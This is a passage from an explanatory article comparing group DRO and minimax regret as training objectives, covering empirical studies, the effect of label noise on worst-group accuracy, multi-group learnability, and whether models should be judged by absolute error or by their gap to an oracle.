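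Few experiments compare the two objectives on real data, and Agarwal and Zhang report none. Most of the published ones use tabular data and fairly simple models.

Zhang and colleagues found small differences between group DRO and minimax regret on the census records, where group DRO had slightly lower loss on the three groups hardest to predict. The differences were clearer in simulated data, in which they reversed 5% to 30% of the labels, depending on the group. Group DRO did better on the two noisiest groups, and minimax regret did better on the other four.

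Mo and colleagues studied 41,799 kidney transplants at 100 American centres. Every case had ended in transplant failure or the patient's death, and the task was to predict how long this took. On the original data, ordinary training, group DRO and minimax regret had similar worst-centre regrets, with ordinary training slightly ahead. When the researchers added random noise to the outcomes at the centre that was already hardest to predict, group DRO's worst-centre regret rose much faster than that of the other methods. This shows that noise can mislead group DRO, but the noise was artificial, and the results on the original data give no reason to prefer group DRO or minimax regret to ordinary training.

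Freni and colleagues trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict house prices in California. They divided 25 counties into five sets, held out each set in turn and trained on the other 20 counties. The table shows the mean squared error in the worst held-out county.

| Held-out set | Ordinary forest | Trained on worst error | Trained on worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
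| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 |

The forest trained to minimize the highest error gave the best result in four of the five sets, and the forest trained to minimize the largest regret did worse than an ordinary forest in the same four. But the results were scored by the highest error, which favours the forest trained to minimize it. The matching test for the forest trained on regret would have been the largest regret in the held-out counties.

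The counties also lack the large differences in noise that minimax regret is meant to handle. Forests trained on other counties had high errors in Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo, but errors were small and similar when each forest predicted its own county. The high errors therefore come mostly from poor fit rather than noise, so subtracting an estimate of the noise helps little and adds a source of error.

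*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) argues for using regret in medical and policy trials, because minimizing worst-case risk can overfit to a few noisy trial sites when noise differs between sites.

### Worst-group accuracy and noisy labels

Many robustness studies report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Researchers often use group DRO to raise it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes large reported gains over ordinary training, but adds that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example and can still produce a classifier about as biased as an ordinary one.

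A group can have the lowest accuracy because its labels are noisy. In this invented example, one group has clean labels and the other has noisy ones.

| | Clean group, % | Noisy group, % | Worst-group accuracy, % | Largest gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle for each group | 98 | 75 | – | – |
| Model A | 85 | 74 | 74 | 13 |
| Model B | 96 | 73 | 73 | 2 |

Model A has the higher worst-group accuracy, although it is 11 points less accurate than model B on the clean group and only one point more accurate on the noisy one.

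It matters where the noise comes from. If annotators made mistakes, the model may be more accurate than it looks. Suppose a share $q$ of a group's labels are wrong at random. A classifier whose true accuracy is $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-q)+(1-a)q=q+(1-2q)a.$$

If a fraction $q = 0.2$ of a group's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 80% on that group, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 77%. Group DRO would concentrate on this group even if the model served it well. Wrong labels also shrink the gap, because they multiply every difference in accuracy by $1-2q$, here 0.6, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. Minimax regret can therefore give too little weight to a group with many wrong labels. Checking a sample of the labels would help with either objective.

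If the outcome itself is uncertain, as with survival after an injury, the errors are real and cleaner labels won't remove them.

Wei and colleagues instead criticize worst-group accuracy for leaving out every group but one. They propose measuring the lowest average accuracy over all mixes of groups within a chosen distance of a reference mix. This equals the average accuracy on the reference mix when the distance is zero, and worst-group accuracy when the distance is large enough. The measure gives the other groups some influence, but it still counts a noisy group as badly served.

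### Near-best performance in every group

Minimax regret keeps the largest gap as small as a single model in the class can. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set a stricter goal, which is a small gap in every group. Given a collection of groups $\mathcal{G}$ and a benchmark class $\mathcal{H}$, they want a predictor $f$ with

$$R_g(f)\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_g(h)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }g\in\mathcal{G},$$

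where $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

This would be easy if the groups didn't overlap and the predictor knew each person's group, because it could use the best benchmark model for each group. If the constant and the coin were two such groups, the predictor would predict 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, and both regrets would be zero. But groups usually overlap. An older woman belongs to both the older patients and the women, and the best models for the two groups may give different predictions for her.

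A suitable predictor can still exist because $f$ does not have to belong to $\mathcal{H}$. For losses such as squared error, the Bayes predictor has the lowest possible expected loss for every input, so it does at least as well as any benchmark model in every group. Rothblum and Yona characterize the losses for which a suitable predictor always exists and give a learning algorithm for them. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

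The result holds only if the groups can be identified from the predictor's inputs. In the coin example they could not be, so each guess had to serve both targets. The benchmark class also matters, because a small gap to a weak class is easy to achieve and means little.

### Whether to judge a model by its errors or its gap

A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much when the best available model would have made the same mistake. The model of police stops that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS had an oracle gap of about zero, but more than 86% of the Black pedestrians it flagged were unarmed. A small oracle gap is therefore not enough to justify deploying a model.

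The gap can also hide unequal treatment. If a hospital records fewer test results for one group of patients, even the best model with those inputs will make many mistakes on that group. The model's gap is then small, and its mistakes count as unavoidable under minimax regret, although the hospital could prevent some by running more tests. Comparing the model with an oracle that has the missing results would reveal this, but it requires data on patients whose results were recorded.

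A defender of the gap can accept these objections, because the gap isn't meant for deciding whether to deploy a model. That decision depends on how the model's absolute risk compares with the risk of whatever people would do without it. If the model's risk is too high, the gap helps determine whether to retrain it or look for better inputs.

The syphilis example shows the two decisions separately. The test designed for 50% prevalence did worse than treating nobody when prevalence was 1% and the costs were the same, so a clinic should not have used it unchanged. But moving the cutoff would have closed its gap to the oracle, whereas retraining the police model would have changed almost nothing.

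This division of labour doesn't settle which objective to use in training, where improving predictions for one group can worsen them for another. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off group may accept doing 0.21 worse on the constant to do 0.03 better on the coin. Someone who weighs all gains and losses equally would refuse that trade, but would also reject model 2, the minimax-regret choice in the second example.

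A developer can combine the two objectives by setting a maximum acceptable loss for every target, then choosing, from the models that stay below it, the one whose largest regret is smallest. With a maximum of 0.6, this gives the guess 0.3 in the coin example and model 3 in the other example. If no model stays below the maximum for some group, the developer can look for better inputs for that group or leave it out of the deployment.
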